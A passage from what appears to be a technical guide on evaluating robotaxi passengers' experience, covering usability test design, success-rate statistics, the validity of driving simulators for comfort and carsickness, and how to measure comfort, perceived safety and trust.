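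The five messages can change in the same way. The request to take over disappears, and a robotaxi passenger doesn't need to know that the automation is engaged, since it always is. The passenger may well want to know why the car has stopped, whether it can reach the address, and whether somebody is dealing with a fault.

### How researchers designed the Level 3 studies

This work was narrow, which matters to planners who borrow from it. In *Usability Evaluation*, Albers, Radlmayr and colleagues (2020) reviewed 16 articles on testing the usability of Level 3 interfaces. Nine reported experiments and seven were theoretical. Of the 13 articles that described test cases, ten included switches between levels of automation, and all ten included a switch to a lower level. A Level 3 interface matters most during these switches, but a robotaxi passenger never experiences them.

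Seven of the nine experiments recruited potential users, in samples of 12 to 57 people. Five of those seven recruited employees of a carmaker, and one of the five also recruited employees of a research institute. They are easy to recruit but may be unusually patient with a confusing display. All 14 articles that described the conditions of use covered a person's first contact with the system. Seven of these also covered repeated use, but none followed people through everyday use over a long period.

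In their review, Albers and colleagues recommend measuring both what people do and what they think of the system. The evaluator counts operating errors, times button presses and records gaze, then has participants fill in the System Usability Scale (a short standard questionnaire) and interviews them briefly. Participants should resemble the eventual users, receive only general information beforehand, and meet ordinary rather than critical situations. All of this suits a robotaxi except the choice of test cases. Albers and colleagues also warn against having people think aloud during timed tasks, since talking affects the timing.

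Questionnaires seem to transfer more easily than driving measures because they were always about the person. But in *Self-report measures for the assessment of human–machine interfaces in automated driving*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019) pointed out that nobody had thoroughly evaluated them for automated-driving interfaces. They gave 57 BMW employees in a driving simulator eight questionnaires on usability, acceptance, trust and user experience. The participants switched the automation on and off and responded to take-over requests, so even a questionnaire that worked well in this study would need to be tested again with passengers.

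### When the best ride has no tasks

Replacing the switches between automation levels with passenger tasks would fix the test cases but leave a deeper problem with the scores. Evaluators usually judge a task by how long people take and how many errors they make, so the best interface is the one that people finish with soonest. This made sense for drivers, who needed to get back to the road, and it also suits office workers entering invoices.

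A passenger may have no other task to return to. For most of a robotaxi ride, nobody on board has to do anything, and some riders sleep. In *Waymo cars will land in Denver “soon”*, a Waymo manager told Chuang (2026) that the company wants its riders to feel tranquility and relaxation. Chuang spent a demonstration ride watching the trip on one of the car's screens, and expected other first-time riders to be busy taking selfies. If a passenger looks at a map for four minutes, it could be because the map is confusing, because the passenger is anxious, or because watching a car drive itself around a park is fun, and an evaluator can't tell which from the time alone.

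Mean completion time can get worse when a ride gets better. Suppose that over several rides a passenger has to respond to ten prompts. Eight are simple confirmations that take 10 seconds each, and two are real problems that take 60 seconds each, so the total is 200 seconds and the mean is 20. The designers then remove the eight confirmations because the car can manage without them. The passenger now spends 120 seconds on prompts, but the mean has tripled to 60. Evaluators should therefore also count how often the passenger had to do something and add up the total time it took.

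Evaluators often define usability more narrowly than ISO, whose definition includes satisfaction and is arguably broad enough to cover a passenger's experience. Of the four articles in the review by Albers and colleagues that cited ISO's definition, three left satisfaction out. Measuring satisfaction with a task also doesn't show whether passengers are satisfied with the ride.

### The tasks that passengers do have

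Passengers still have tasks. They have to find the right car, which is hard when a fleet of identical vehicles is collecting people outside a concert. There is no driver to wave, wait for a slow walker or explain why the doors won't open. The passenger and the interface now have to handle several jobs that a taxi driver used to do, and some of these are rarely needed but matter a great deal when they are.

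The tests listed below are based on these jobs and use NHTSA's idea of fixed start and end states. Their criteria are a starting point for a planner, not a published standard.

| Task | Start of the test | The passenger succeeds if they |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right car | At the kerb, with an identical car nearby | Go to the booked car without trying the other one's door |
| Get in | Beside the locked car | Are seated and belted, with the doors shut, without help |
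| Start the ride | Seated in the waiting car | Set the car off on purpose, when ready |
| Change the destination | During the ride | Enter the new address and can say where the car is now going |
| Ask the car to stop | During the ride, in traffic | Make the request and stay seated until the car has pulled over |
| Reach support | During an unexplained halt | Speak to a person and can say what will happen next |
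| Leave safely | At the kerb on a closed site, as a cyclist approaches | Check before opening the door, let the cyclist pass and get out on the safer side |
| Act in an emergency | In a parked car with staged smoke and a dead screen | Get out within the time available for that hazard |

Several criteria cover what the passenger understands as well as what the car does. Someone who asks the car to stop may expect it to halt at once. If it continues for 200 metres to find a safe place, they may press the button again or reach for the door. The system has worked correctly, but the interface has failed to explain the delay. Asking passengers what they expect to happen next is useful, as long as any timing has finished.

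Some of these tests should still be timed, but the limit should come from the passenger's situation rather than the interface. If a car waits five minutes at the kerb before cancelling the ride, the passenger needs to find it within five minutes. If engineers calculate that people have 60 seconds to leave a cabin filling with smoke, that is the limit for the test. For changing a destination, the limit might be the time until the car reaches the next turn. If two passengers both finish before the turn, the one who took 12 seconds has not had a better ride than the one who took 20.

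The list also needs at least one thing that passengers should leave alone. Chuang reports that the Waymo cars in Denver carry a sign telling riders not to touch the steering wheel. A test of that sign has no completion time, because the passenger succeeds by not touching the wheel for the entire ride.

Running all of these tests during one ride would spoil the evaluation of the ride itself. A passenger who has to change the destination, call support and request a stop within 20 minutes is unlikely to find the ride relaxing. Every ride involves finding the car, getting in and starting, so the evaluator can observe those tasks as they occur. The passenger can then travel undisturbed and give their opinion of the journey. The evaluator can stage the remaining tasks afterwards, ideally without demonstrating them beforehand, since many riders will first try each one when they need it.

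### What 20 successes out of 20 prove

A planner then has to decide how many participants must succeed. One rule of thumb in automotive testing is that 20 successes out of 20 support the claim that at least 85% of the target population would succeed. If the true rate were 85%, all 20 people in a random sample would succeed only about 4% of the time.

Let p be the true share of passengers who would succeed. If the participants are a random sample and do not influence each other, the chance that all 20 succeed is p multiplied by itself 20 times, or p²⁰. If p were 0.95, a perfect score would turn up 36% of the time, so it can't rule out a failure rate of one in 20. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

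p²⁰ = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

After 20 successes out of 20, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least about 86%. The failure rate could still be nearly 14%, or about one passenger in seven. If one of the 20 fails, the lower bound drops to about 78%. NHTSA's distraction rule is looser still, since it requires only 21 successes out of 24, which gives a lower bound of about 71%.

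How much this matters depends on the task. If one passenger in seven can't change the destination, the company will get complaints and support calls. If one in seven can't open the door of a smoke-filled car, people may die. The sample needed for stronger evidence grows quickly, even when nobody fails:

| Success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Participants needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
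| 86% | 20 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

These figures are too optimistic if the participants are calmer or more capable than real passengers. A frightened family at night could do worse than twenty carmaker employees who know that the smoke is artificial and that a colleague is standing outside.

Small samples are much better at finding faults than at proving their absence. If a design flaw stops one person in four, the chance that at least one of 20 participants will fail is 99.7%. A sensible sequence is to test an emergency function on 20 people, fix whatever goes wrong, and keep testing new groups until nobody fails. A larger trial is worth the money only after that, and it need not involve a ride. Finding the manual door release takes a minute or two in a parked car, so testing 299 people takes only days.

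## What simulator fidelity means for someone who is not steering

Researchers can test a door release in a parked car, but not how people feel when a car brakes hard or pulls out around a lorry. They have mostly studied those feelings in driving simulators, which appeared in 71% of the papers that Frison and colleagues reviewed.

Researchers often use driving simulators but rarely check them against real roads. *PORTOBELLO* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a review by Wynne and colleagues that found only 44 such checks among 21,312 publications on driving simulation. Only half of the simulators checked proved valid, and some were valid on one measure but not on others. These checks compared simulated driving with real driving, so even a good result may be weak evidence that a simulator is valid for studying passengers.

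### Validity for drivers and for passengers

Physical validity is how closely a simulator reproduces a journey's physical features, such as the cabin, the view and the acceleration. Behavioural validity is how closely people's behaviour, performance and experience in the simulator match those on a real road. Greater physical validity doesn't guarantee greater behavioural validity. Some earlier experiments found that sharper displays did not improve people's driving.

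Validating a simulator usually means checking that people drive in it much as they do on the road. In *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*, Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2015) compared five simulators at the carmaker Daimler with a real German motorway. The 310 participants, each tested in one of the six settings, followed another car at 90 km/h while doing tasks such as phoning a contact or entering an address. They weaved about as much in the two moving simulators as on the road, and clearly more in the three stationary ones. But the differences between tasks were much the same in every setting, so Klüver and colleagues judged all five simulators suitable for comparing tasks.

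A laboratory can reasonably use a fixed simulator to find out which of two menus distracts drivers more. But the measures of distraction, such as lane position, headway and task time, don't depend on a passenger's sense of motion, so they don't show whether a passenger would find the braking comfortable.

A driver sees the car drift, turns the wheel and sees the result. Steering relies mostly on vision, so people can steer tolerably well in a simulator that never moves. Motion is a large part of what passengers are judging, and they can't do anything to make up for its absence. Drivers also know when the car is about to brake because they do the braking, whereas passengers may be looking at their phones and not expect it.

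Risk causes a similar problem. A driver may brake for a virtual lorry out of habit, and the timing may even be realistic, but a passenger has to say how dangerous the moment felt while knowing there is no lorry. Their trust rating is also hard to interpret, because it is easy to trust a car that can't hurt you.

### Relative and absolute validity

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as the road. It has relative validity if it reproduces the differences between conditions. Suppose passengers rate three ways of braking for comfort on a scale from 1 to 7:

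| | Gentle | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Simulator A | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Simulator B | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulator C | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Simulator A has absolute validity. Simulator B's ratings are all a point too low, but the differences between them are correct, so it has relative validity. Simulator C gets only the order right. Klüver and colleagues would not call this relative validity because they require equal differences, but other researchers accept the same order and direction. A planner therefore has to check which definition a paper uses before relying on its conclusion about validity.

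Relative validity is enough for choosing between two braking styles. Setting a limit, such as the hardest braking that most passengers will accept, requires absolute validity, which Simulator C lacks because it would make hard braking look nearly harmless.

### Comfort on a test track and in a simulator

In 2017, researchers at Daimler and two German universities published the first check of this kind for people who weren't driving. Of the 72 participants, 28 rode in a self-driving Mercedes on a 280-metre test track. The other 44 rode in the moving simulator that Klüver and colleagues had used, with 22 in each of two set-ups.

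Each participant experienced six versions of a lane change around a stationary car and six versions of braking from 50 km/h behind a slower one. The lane changes varied in strength and timing, with peak sideways acceleration between 0.43 and 2.68 m/s². The braking varied in how early and how abruptly it began. After each manoeuvre, participants rated how well it matched their idea of comfortable automated driving on a scale from 1 to 7.

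The simulator is a dome containing a full-size car. It stands on a platform with six extending legs, which slides along a 12.5-metre rail. Engineers can mount the car across the rail, which leaves plenty of room for sideways motion, or along it, which favours braking. They played back the accelerations recorded on the track at different motion scalings, the share of the real acceleration that a simulator reproduces.

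| | Car across the rail | Car along the rail |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling of sideways motion | 100% | 50% |
| Scaling of braking | About 17% | 60% |
| Lane change: ratings differ overall from the track | 0.15 (p = 0.005) | 0.04 (p = 0.17) |
| Lane change: gaps between versions differ from the track | 0.17 (p < 0.0001) | 0.03 (p = 0.16) |
| Braking: ratings differ overall from the track | 0.08 (p = 0.05) | 0.01 (p = 0.42) |
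| Braking: gaps between versions differ from the track | 0.05 (p = 0.05) | 0.03 (p = 0.24) |

The effect sizes are on a scale from 0 to 1 and measure the share of variation an effect accounts for, leaving aside the other effects in the analysis. For comparison, the choice of manoeuvre had effects of about 0.5, so people did notice the differences between versions.

Only the set-up with the car along the rail passed, and it did so for both manoeuvres. The lane change result is surprising because the other set-up reproduced the sideways motion at full strength, yet did much worse. As peak sideways acceleration increased, comfort fell far more steeply in that set-up than on the track. This may be because people underestimate speed in a virtual scene, so full-strength motion feels too violent for the speed they think they are going. The Daimler team found this plausible but did not test it.

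They recommend scaling motion to about 50 to 60%. This agrees with earlier experiments in which people steered through a slalom and preferred, or drove best with, roughly 40 to 75% of the real sideways motion. But the Daimler experiment compared only two set-ups, which differed in both directions of motion, so it shows that one combination worked reasonably well, not that 55% is better than 40% or 75%.

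The evidence for absolute validity is also weaker than it sounds, because it consists of a failure to find a significant difference. With groups of 28 and 22, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and it could easily miss a smaller one.

A planner who wants to claim absolute validity should decide beforehand how large a difference between simulator and road ratings would matter, then use an equivalence test to show that the true difference is smaller. Suppose the limit is half a point on the seven-point scale and ratings have a standard deviation of one point. If the simulator and the road give the same true average, the planner needs about 70 people in each setting for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If the same people try both, and their two ratings have a correlation of 0.6, about 30 people are enough.

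The participants also differed from robotaxi passengers. All held a driving licence, and those on the track took over after every manoeuvre to drive the car back to the start. They judged comfort over a few seconds at a time while paying attention to the manoeuvre. Someone reading on the way to work might judge the same lane change differently, and might feel sick after half an hour of such driving.

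### How much room a simulator needs

Simulators have trouble with slow changes of speed because these take up space. Suppose a car in traffic gently speeds up and then slows down again, with an acceleration that follows a sine wave. Let a be the peak acceleration and f the number of cycles per second. If a platform reproduces this motion from rest, its speed after t seconds is:

speed = (a ÷ 2πf) × (1 − cos 2πft)

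This is never negative, so the platform travels in one direction for the whole cycle. Its average speed is a ÷ 2πf and the cycle lasts 1 ÷ f seconds, so it covers:

distance = a ÷ (2πf²)

For a peak of 1 m/s² at 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds, the distance is 1 ÷ (2π × 0.04), or about 4 metres. Bos, Nooij and Souman (2021), in *(Im)possibilities of studying carsickness in a driving simulator*, give the same figure and note that platforms on six legs can typically move less than 1 to 2 metres from end to end. Halving the motion reduces the distance to 2 metres, which is still too far for most of these platforms.

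A continuous back-and-forth motion needs less room, because the platform keeps returning over the same stretch. The distance from end to end is then a ÷ (2π²f²):

| Frequency, with a peak of 1 m/s² | One cycle, starting and ending at rest | Continuous back-and-forth motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 15.9 m | 5.1 m |
| 0.2 Hz | 4.0 m | 1.3 m |
| 0.4 Hz | 1.0 m | 0.3 m |

A large platform can therefore rock someone at 0.2 Hz indefinitely, but it can't reproduce a car speeding up and slowing down once, as it ordinarily would, at the same frequency. Real traffic consists largely of such irregular events.

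Sustained braking is even harder to reproduce. When a car stops from 50 km/h at a steady 2 m/s², the passenger feels a backward acceleration for about 7 seconds. To reproduce it in full, a platform starting from rest would have to travel 48 metres, and it would be moving at 50 km/h by the end.

Engineers have two main ways around this, besides scaling. One is a washout filter, which reproduces the start of an acceleration and then moves the platform back towards the middle. The other is to tilt the cabin, so that part of gravity presses the passenger forwards or backwards as braking or accelerating would. Imitating 1 m/s² takes a tilt of about 6 degrees. But engineers usually limit the tilting to 2 or 3 degrees per second so that people don't notice it, and even at 3 degrees per second the cabin takes two seconds to reach that angle, by which time a brief touch of the brakes would be over.

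### Carsickness

These limits matter most for carsickness. At a given acceleration, people are most likely to feel sick when the motion repeats at about 0.17 Hz, or one cycle every six seconds. Simulators are therefore weakest at the frequencies where cars are most likely to make people ill.

Bos and colleagues, writing partly in response to the Daimler experiment, doubt that its encouraging result for comfort extends to sickness. They argue that researchers cannot study carsickness in a fixed simulator. The participant may see a bend, but the balance organs in the inner ear detect only gravity. The participant may well feel sick, but from a conflict that doesn't occur in a real car.

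In a moving simulator, scaling, washout and tilt all create motion that differs from the car's. The picture is also a problem because all of it is the same distance from the eye, whatever distance it represents. Bos and colleagues conclude that a simulator can produce genuine carsickness only if it shows no artificial view through the windows and can reproduce the car's real motion. They would call sickness that occurs only in the simulated ride "simulator sickness".

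A motion experiment can still be useful within those limits. Bos and colleagues cite work in which 2 metres of travel was enough to make blindfolded people feel significantly sick. When travel is limited, the most sickening frequency rises to 0.35 Hz, because the platform can produce stronger accelerations at that frequency. Such a set-up could test whether a warning sound before each movement or a different seating position reduces sickness, but it would cover only a narrow range of car motion.

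In *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research*, Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues (2023) had the same 25 people ride in a real car on a Dutch airfield and in a moving simulator that played back the same route, usually about two weeks apart. The researchers randomized which ride each person took first. Participants did Sudoku puzzles throughout, with a prize for the best result, so that they would look away from the road. The ride alternated between steady driving at 30 km/h and deliberately unpleasant driving, with slaloms and stop-and-go movements at 0.2 Hz.

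Every 30 seconds, participants rated their sickness from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). The average was 3.43 in the car and 1.33 in the simulator. Of the 24 people with complete ratings, 14 (58%) stopped the car ride early because of sickness, but nobody stopped the simulator ride. In both settings, sickness rose faster during the unpleasant driving, and people who felt worse in one tended to feel worse in the other (r = 0.57).

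Talsma and colleagues conclude that the simulator had relative validity. Their definition is looser than that of Klüver and colleagues or the Daimler team, because they look for a strong correlation and don't require equal gaps between conditions. They also claim absolute validity for the time people took to reach each level of sickness. People took longer in the simulator (p = 0.029), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, which is only weak evidence that the times were the same.

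The simulator's nominal motion scaling was 70% forwards and backwards and 50% sideways, close to what the Daimler experiment had recommended. But a filter then removed most of the slow motion, with a cut-off at about 1.4 Hz for sideways movement. For a simple filter of this type, the share of sideways acceleration left at 0.2 Hz, the frequency of the slalom, is:

0.5 × (0.2 ÷ 1.4) ÷ √(1 + (0.2 ÷ 1.4)²) ≈ 0.07

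So the simulator reproduced only about 7% of the motion most likely to make people sick, which probably explains much of the difference. Anyone planning a study should check how much motion remains at the frequency they care about, because a simulator with a headline figure of 50% can still lose nearly all the motion at that frequency.

Talsma and colleagues suggest that researchers could convert simulator results into car results with a factor specific to the simulator. Their averages give a factor of about 2.6 (3.43 ÷ 1.33), but it would work badly for individuals. It predicts a car score of 0 for someone who scored 0 in the simulator, and 7.7 for someone who scored 3. The study's correlation and standard deviations imply that these people would score about 2.3 and 4.9 on average, so a passenger who feels fine in the simulator could still feel ill on the road.

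Papaioannou and Shyrokau (2026), in *Does the Testing Environment Matter?*, added public roads to the comparison. They took the accelerations recorded on a road drive, which other researchers had reproduced on a test track, and played them back in a simulator in Delft. The 28 simulator participants watched sports videos on a tablet and rated their sickness every minute for up to 25 minutes. A different group of 47 people had done both the road and track rides.

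The motion dose, a standard measure of accumulated motion that gives most weight to the frequencies that cause sickness, was 9 to 10 times lower in the simulator than in the car. People's worst sickness ratings averaged 1.07 in the simulator, 2.34 on the track and 2.74 on the road. The track and road results were close, which is encouraging for planners who can't experiment in public traffic.

The overall effect of the setting was not statistically significant, although sickness clearly grew more slowly in the simulator. Differences began to appear after about 14 minutes, but almost none of the minute-by-minute comparisons were significant after correction. Papaioannou and Shyrokau suggest that simulator results might be valid up to a certain level of sickness. They may be right, but early agreement between the settings is weak evidence for this, since few people feel ill in the first ten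 minutes of any ride. The groups also differed in average age (22 and 28), though they were about equally prone to motion sickness.

Sickness was about 61% lower in the simulator than in a real vehicle, both in this experiment and in the one by Talsma and colleagues. This match doesn't establish a general rule, because one figure comes from average ratings and the other from peak ratings. Papaioannou and Shyrokau also cite evidence that the same ride causes different amounts of sickness in different simulators.

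Drivers can show the opposite pattern. In the motorway comparison by Klüver and colleagues, sickness scores averaged 6 on the real road and between 13 and 24 in the simulators, probably because drivers seldom get carsick and the simulators mainly added symptoms of their own. Passengers looking down at a puzzle do get carsick, and the simulator took away most of the cause. Sickness in a simulator therefore doesn't reliably predict sickness in a car for either group.

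### Headsets and simulators on real roads

Virtual reality headsets are a cheaper way to surround people with a simulated ride, and researchers have adopted them quickly. *A Systematic Review of Virtual Reality Applications for Automated Driving* covers 176 papers from 2009 to 2020. It cites a comparison which found that headset studies don't fully replace field studies but can convey the overall principles, or "the story", behind a user study.

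A passenger can also wear a headset in a moving car, which supplies real acceleration without a rail or a platform. This is one form of on-road simulator, in which a person drives a real vehicle while other equipment creates the impression of a driverless ride. Yeo, Kim and Kim (2020) ran a user study across six platforms in *Toward Immersive Self-Driving Simulations* because existing validity studies dealt with manual driving. Yeo's group also built MAXIM, in which the passenger's headset combines a virtual self-driving car with live 360-degree video of the surroundings.

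Zou, O'Hern and colleagues (2021), in *On-road virtual reality autonomous vehicle (VRAV) simulator*, separated the effect of the headset from that of the car. Twenty-eight people took the same short trip along a road next to a university campus in a real car and in a laboratory, each with and without a headset. In the car without a headset, they saw the real road, and a partition hid the driver. The other three versions used a virtual copy of the route.

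| Average score | Car, no headset | Car, headset | Laboratory, headset | Laboratory, screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of physical space (maximum 5) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| How natural and believable it seemed (maximum 5) | 4.55 | 4.01 | 3.85 | 3.35 |
| Engagement (maximum 5) | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.79 | 3.17 |
| Sickness symptoms (higher is worse) | 4.1 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 5.9 |
| Realism (maximum 10) | Not asked | 7.29 | 7.46 | 4.96 |

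The two headset versions make the fairest comparison, because participants saw the same virtual scene in both. Real motion raised participants' sense of physical space by only 0.14 points and did not raise the realism score. Replacing the laboratory's screens with a headset made a much larger difference. The gap between the two versions without a headset is harder to interpret, because one showed a real street and the other a virtual one.

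Motion may still matter to passengers. The route was only a kilometre long, took about two minutes and had little traffic, so there wasn't much motion to feel apart from a roundabout and some speed humps. Participants did notice that the humps they saw matched the bumps they felt. Outside sounds were more of a problem, because people could hear rain or an approaching vehicle that wasn't in the virtual scene.

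The sickness scores are probably too low for the general public because Zou and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of motion sickness or simulator sickness. Even in this group, headsets clearly increased symptoms. Participants on the road also sat in the passenger seat but saw themselves behind a virtual steering wheel on the other side of the car, in a system that Zou and colleagues describe as Level 3. That could confuse someone who is supposed to feel like a passenger.

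Bu and colleagues used a headset that adds virtual objects to live video of the surroundings. Their Portobello system tracks the car's position on a detailed map, so researchers can place the same virtual pedestrian at the same crossing in the laboratory and on the road. They had 32 people ride a loop on Roosevelt Island in New York, both in a fixed laboratory simulator and in a real car. At some crossings, the car stopped and prompted the passenger to press a button on a phone when it was safe to continue.

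The participants felt safer in the laboratory than on the road, with average ratings of 4.58 and 4.16 out of 5. Bu and colleagues calculated that the data were about 3.5 times as likely if the settings differed as if they didn't, which is moderate evidence of a difference. One participant called the road version "the only one in which I can realistically feel unsafe". A planner who measures perceived safety only in a laboratory may therefore get scores that are too high.

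Trust averaged 3.52 in the laboratory and 3.71 on the road, and the data moderately favoured no difference. But the two ratings may not measure the same thing, because some of the trust on the road was probably trust in the researcher driving the car. Participants knew that a researcher was driving, since the sound of the pedals and steering had given it away in pilot sessions. One admitted forgetting to pretend that an AI was driving.

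Participants looked around more naturally in the real car. In the laboratory, they mostly faced forwards unless a virtual pedestrian appeared. A fixed simulator may therefore affect where people look, regardless of the design being tested, which matters when researchers record gaze as a possible sign of worry.

Even a real road didn't make virtual pedestrians fully convincing. At the first staged crossing, 11 participants told the car to go while a pedestrian was about to cross, which led to six virtual collisions. Four of the six people involved were in the real car. Bu and colleagues don't expect the same people to run over a real pedestrian. They also suspect the unfamiliar road setting overwhelmed people who tried it first.

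The headset caused many of the complaints. People found it heavy, and its picture shook on bumps. Discomfort averaged 2.35 on the road and 1.71 in the laboratory. Bu and colleagues say these problems masked the enjoyment and discomfort of the ride, which they were trying to measure. A real car without a headset is better for measuring those.

### Choosing a simulator for the question

The table below applies these findings to questions a planner might have. A "yes" assumes that the participants and route resemble those of the eventual service.

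| Question | Fixed simulator | Moving simulator | On-road simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can passengers understand a message or change the destination? | Yes | Yes, but the motion is rarely worth the cost | Yes, if any headset lets them see the controls |
| Which of two braking styles is more comfortable? | No | Yes, after a check against a road or track | Yes |
| How hard can the car brake before passengers object? | No | Only with absolute validity for that manoeuvre | Yes |
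| Which driving style causes more carsickness? | No | Possibly, if passengers look away from the road | Yes, without a headset |
| How many passengers will get carsick? | No | No | Yes, without a headset and on rides of normal length |
| How frightening is a near-collision? | No, though it can show whether people understood what happened | Only roughly, because people know they are safe | Only roughly if the hazard is virtual |
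| How much do passengers trust a driverless car? | Only as a first impression | Only as a first impression | Only if they believe that no human is driving |

Bu and colleagues recommend running a study in the laboratory first and then repeating it on the road. This makes sense for an explanation on a screen. Testing fifty people in a fixed simulator can cheaply show which of four messages best explains a sudden stop, and a smaller group can then read that message in a real car just after it has braked. For carsickness, if a fixed simulator can't produce the effect and a moving one reproduces 7% of its cause, the money for the laboratory stage is probably better spent on a test track.

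## Choosing what to ask passengers

Evaluators who give passengers a ride, in a simulator or a real car, have to decide what to ask them about it. A passenger can feel safe and nauseated at the same time, so "How was the ride?" is a reasonable first question but not enough on its own. Seven qualities cover most of what researchers have proposed measuring in place of driving performance.

| Quality | What the evaluator wants to know |
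|---|---|
| Comfort and discomfort | How easy and pleasant the ride feels, and what is unpleasant about it |
| Perceived safety | How safe the passenger feels at a given moment |
| Trust | Whether the passenger expects the car to do its job when they can't be sure that it will |
| Sense of control | Whether the passenger believes they can influence what the car does |
| Motion sickness | How ill the motion makes the passenger |
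| Psychological needs | Whether the ride leaves the passenger feeling, for example, independent or capable |
| Freedom to use the time | Whether the passenger can do what they would like to do on the way |

### When the qualities come apart

Good results on these qualities tend to go together, but there are exceptions.

Suppose a robotaxi passenger is comfortable and trusts the car completely, partly because he believes staff watch the cabin camera throughout every ride. He gets chest pains and waits for somebody to notice. If nobody is watching, his misunderstanding is dangerous, and an evaluator couldn't detect it from his high ratings for comfort and trust.

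Comfort and trust can also move in opposite directions. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), passengers' comfort dipped slightly when a gently driven car braked for a pedestrian, then generally rose once it had stopped. Some said the timely braking had increased their trust. An evaluator who looked only at the dip would have rated the manoeuvre poorly even though it reassured some passengers.

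Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, interviewed 27 people aged 61 to 88 after a 20-minute ride around Delft in a van that they believed was driving itself. Screens replaced the view through the windows. One passenger reported feeling comfortable but "a bit dizzy". Another was very comfortable, but only because a man in the front could step in. That answer is weak evidence of how the passenger would feel in a robotaxi with no one in the front.

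A third passenger said that trusting the car and feeling safe were "the same thing". This is a problem for questionnaires that measure the two separately. If the scores match, the passenger may have made two judgements that agree, or may have treated both questions as the same. It helps to ask about different things, with one question about how safe they felt when the car turned left just now and another about whether they would expect it to cope with the same turn in heavy rain.

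### Comfort and discomfort

Researchers don't agree on whether comfort and discomfort are opposites. Peng (2024), in *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving*, traces the disagreement to research on chairs. Some researchers defined comfort as the absence of discomfort, and others put the two at opposite ends of one scale. A third group found that they had different causes, with discomfort coming from pain and stiffness and comfort from feeling relaxed and well. Discomfort also tended to outweigh comfort, so a sore back could spoil an otherwise pleasant chair.

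Devriendt, Sarrazin and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Sensor Setup for In Situ Comparison of Driving Dynamics*, treated comfort and discomfort as one continuum, which is simple and probably good enough for ranking three driving styles. But on a single scale, a passenger who is enjoying the view but has a stiff neck has to choose a number in the middle, and so does a passenger who feels nothing in particular. Rating comfort and discomfort separately would distinguish the two passengers.

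Peng defines comfort in an automated vehicle as "subjective feelings of ease and pleasantness", which change with the passenger's expectations, the traffic and how the car communicates. This definition builds on *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving* (Peng, Horn and colleagues, 2024), which brought nine experts together online for two hours. The experts listed words for comfortable and uncomfortable rides in taxis, buses and trains, then did the same for automated vehicles. They kept all the words for existing vehicles and added others, such as good communication and a car whose abilities match what its riders expect. They produced more words for discomfort than for comfort, and concluded that removing discomfort is not enough to make a ride comfortable.

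The resulting framework has two layers, and driving style and traffic affect both. The physical layer includes acceleration, vibration, temperature, noise and the seat. The psychological layer includes trust, perceived safety, privacy, awareness of what is happening, whether the driving feels natural, whether the ride meets expectations, and whether the passenger can do other things.

Nine experts agreed on the vocabulary, but all nine were co-authors of the paper, and their agreement doesn't test it. The Delft interviews provide some independent support, since passengers raised most of the same matters. Six of the 27 passengers also mentioned the temperature or stuffy air in the van, which had no air conditioning. An evaluator who tested gentle braking on a cool day and hard braking on a hot one could easily attribute discomfort from the heat to the braking.

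A planner can choose from several ride-comfort scales:

- **SAE J1060** runs from 1 to 10. According to Bhide and colleagues, ratings of 1 to 4 are unacceptable, 5 is neutral, and 6 to 10 are acceptable. SAE wrote it for judging the noise and ride comfort of tyres, so it suits the physical layer best.
- **A six-part checklist**, which researchers adapted from chairs for an automated shuttle, covers seating, noise, acceleration and braking, vibration, temperature and personal space. The evaluator reports each rating separately.
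- **The Disco-scale** has 14 items on discomfort in automated driving, each with a 5-point answer. They cover safety margins, such as the distance to other cars, and parts of the system.
- **A single overall rating**, for example from 0 ("completely uncomfortable") to 10 ("completely comfortable"), is quick enough to repeat after every manoeuvre.

Averages can hide the passengers who matter most. Suppose ten people rate a ride on J1060 at 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 3, 3 and 2. The mean is 6.4, in the acceptable range, but three of the ten found the ride unacceptable. It is better to report that share alongside the mean.

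Single ratings are also hard to compare between studies. *Measuring Passengers' Comfort and Perceived Safety in Automated Driving* (Peng, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2025) mentions scales with 5, 11 and 100 points. On one of them, 1 meant "very comfortable", while on another, 0 was the worst score. Converting 5-point ratings to a 100-point scale doesn't solve this, because people may use the middle of each scale differently.

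Satisfaction is a separate matter, which *Passenger Well-being in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sauer, 2020) describes as a judgement of how an experience compared with what the person expected. Someone who expected to be terrified may be very satisfied with a mediocre ride. Many of the Delft passengers said the ride was better than they had expected, but this partly reflects their expectations. Asking passengers what they expect before the ride makes such answers easier to interpret.

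### Perceived safety and trust

Perceived safety is how safe passengers feel at a given moment, and they can feel safer or less safe than they actually are. A car that passes a cyclist with a safe but unusual movement may frighten its passenger, especially if it gives no sign of what it is about to do.

Peng and Bazilinskyy's group note that neither comfort nor perceived safety has a commonly accepted, validated scale for automated vehicles. One workable option is for passengers to rate the perceived risk of each section of the route on a slider from 0 to 100, which is the better method for finding a frightening junction. For comparing whole rides, a better option is three items from research on partly automated cars, which cover how safe, relaxed and anxious passengers feel. If passengers answer from 1 to 5, the evaluator subtracts the anxiety answer from 6 and averages the result with the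 other two answers. Someone who answers 4, 4 and 2 scores (4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4.

Trust is about what the passenger expects the car to do. The most widely cited definition, from Lee and See (2004), is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A passenger can feel safe sleeping in a parked robotaxi without having much trust in its driving.

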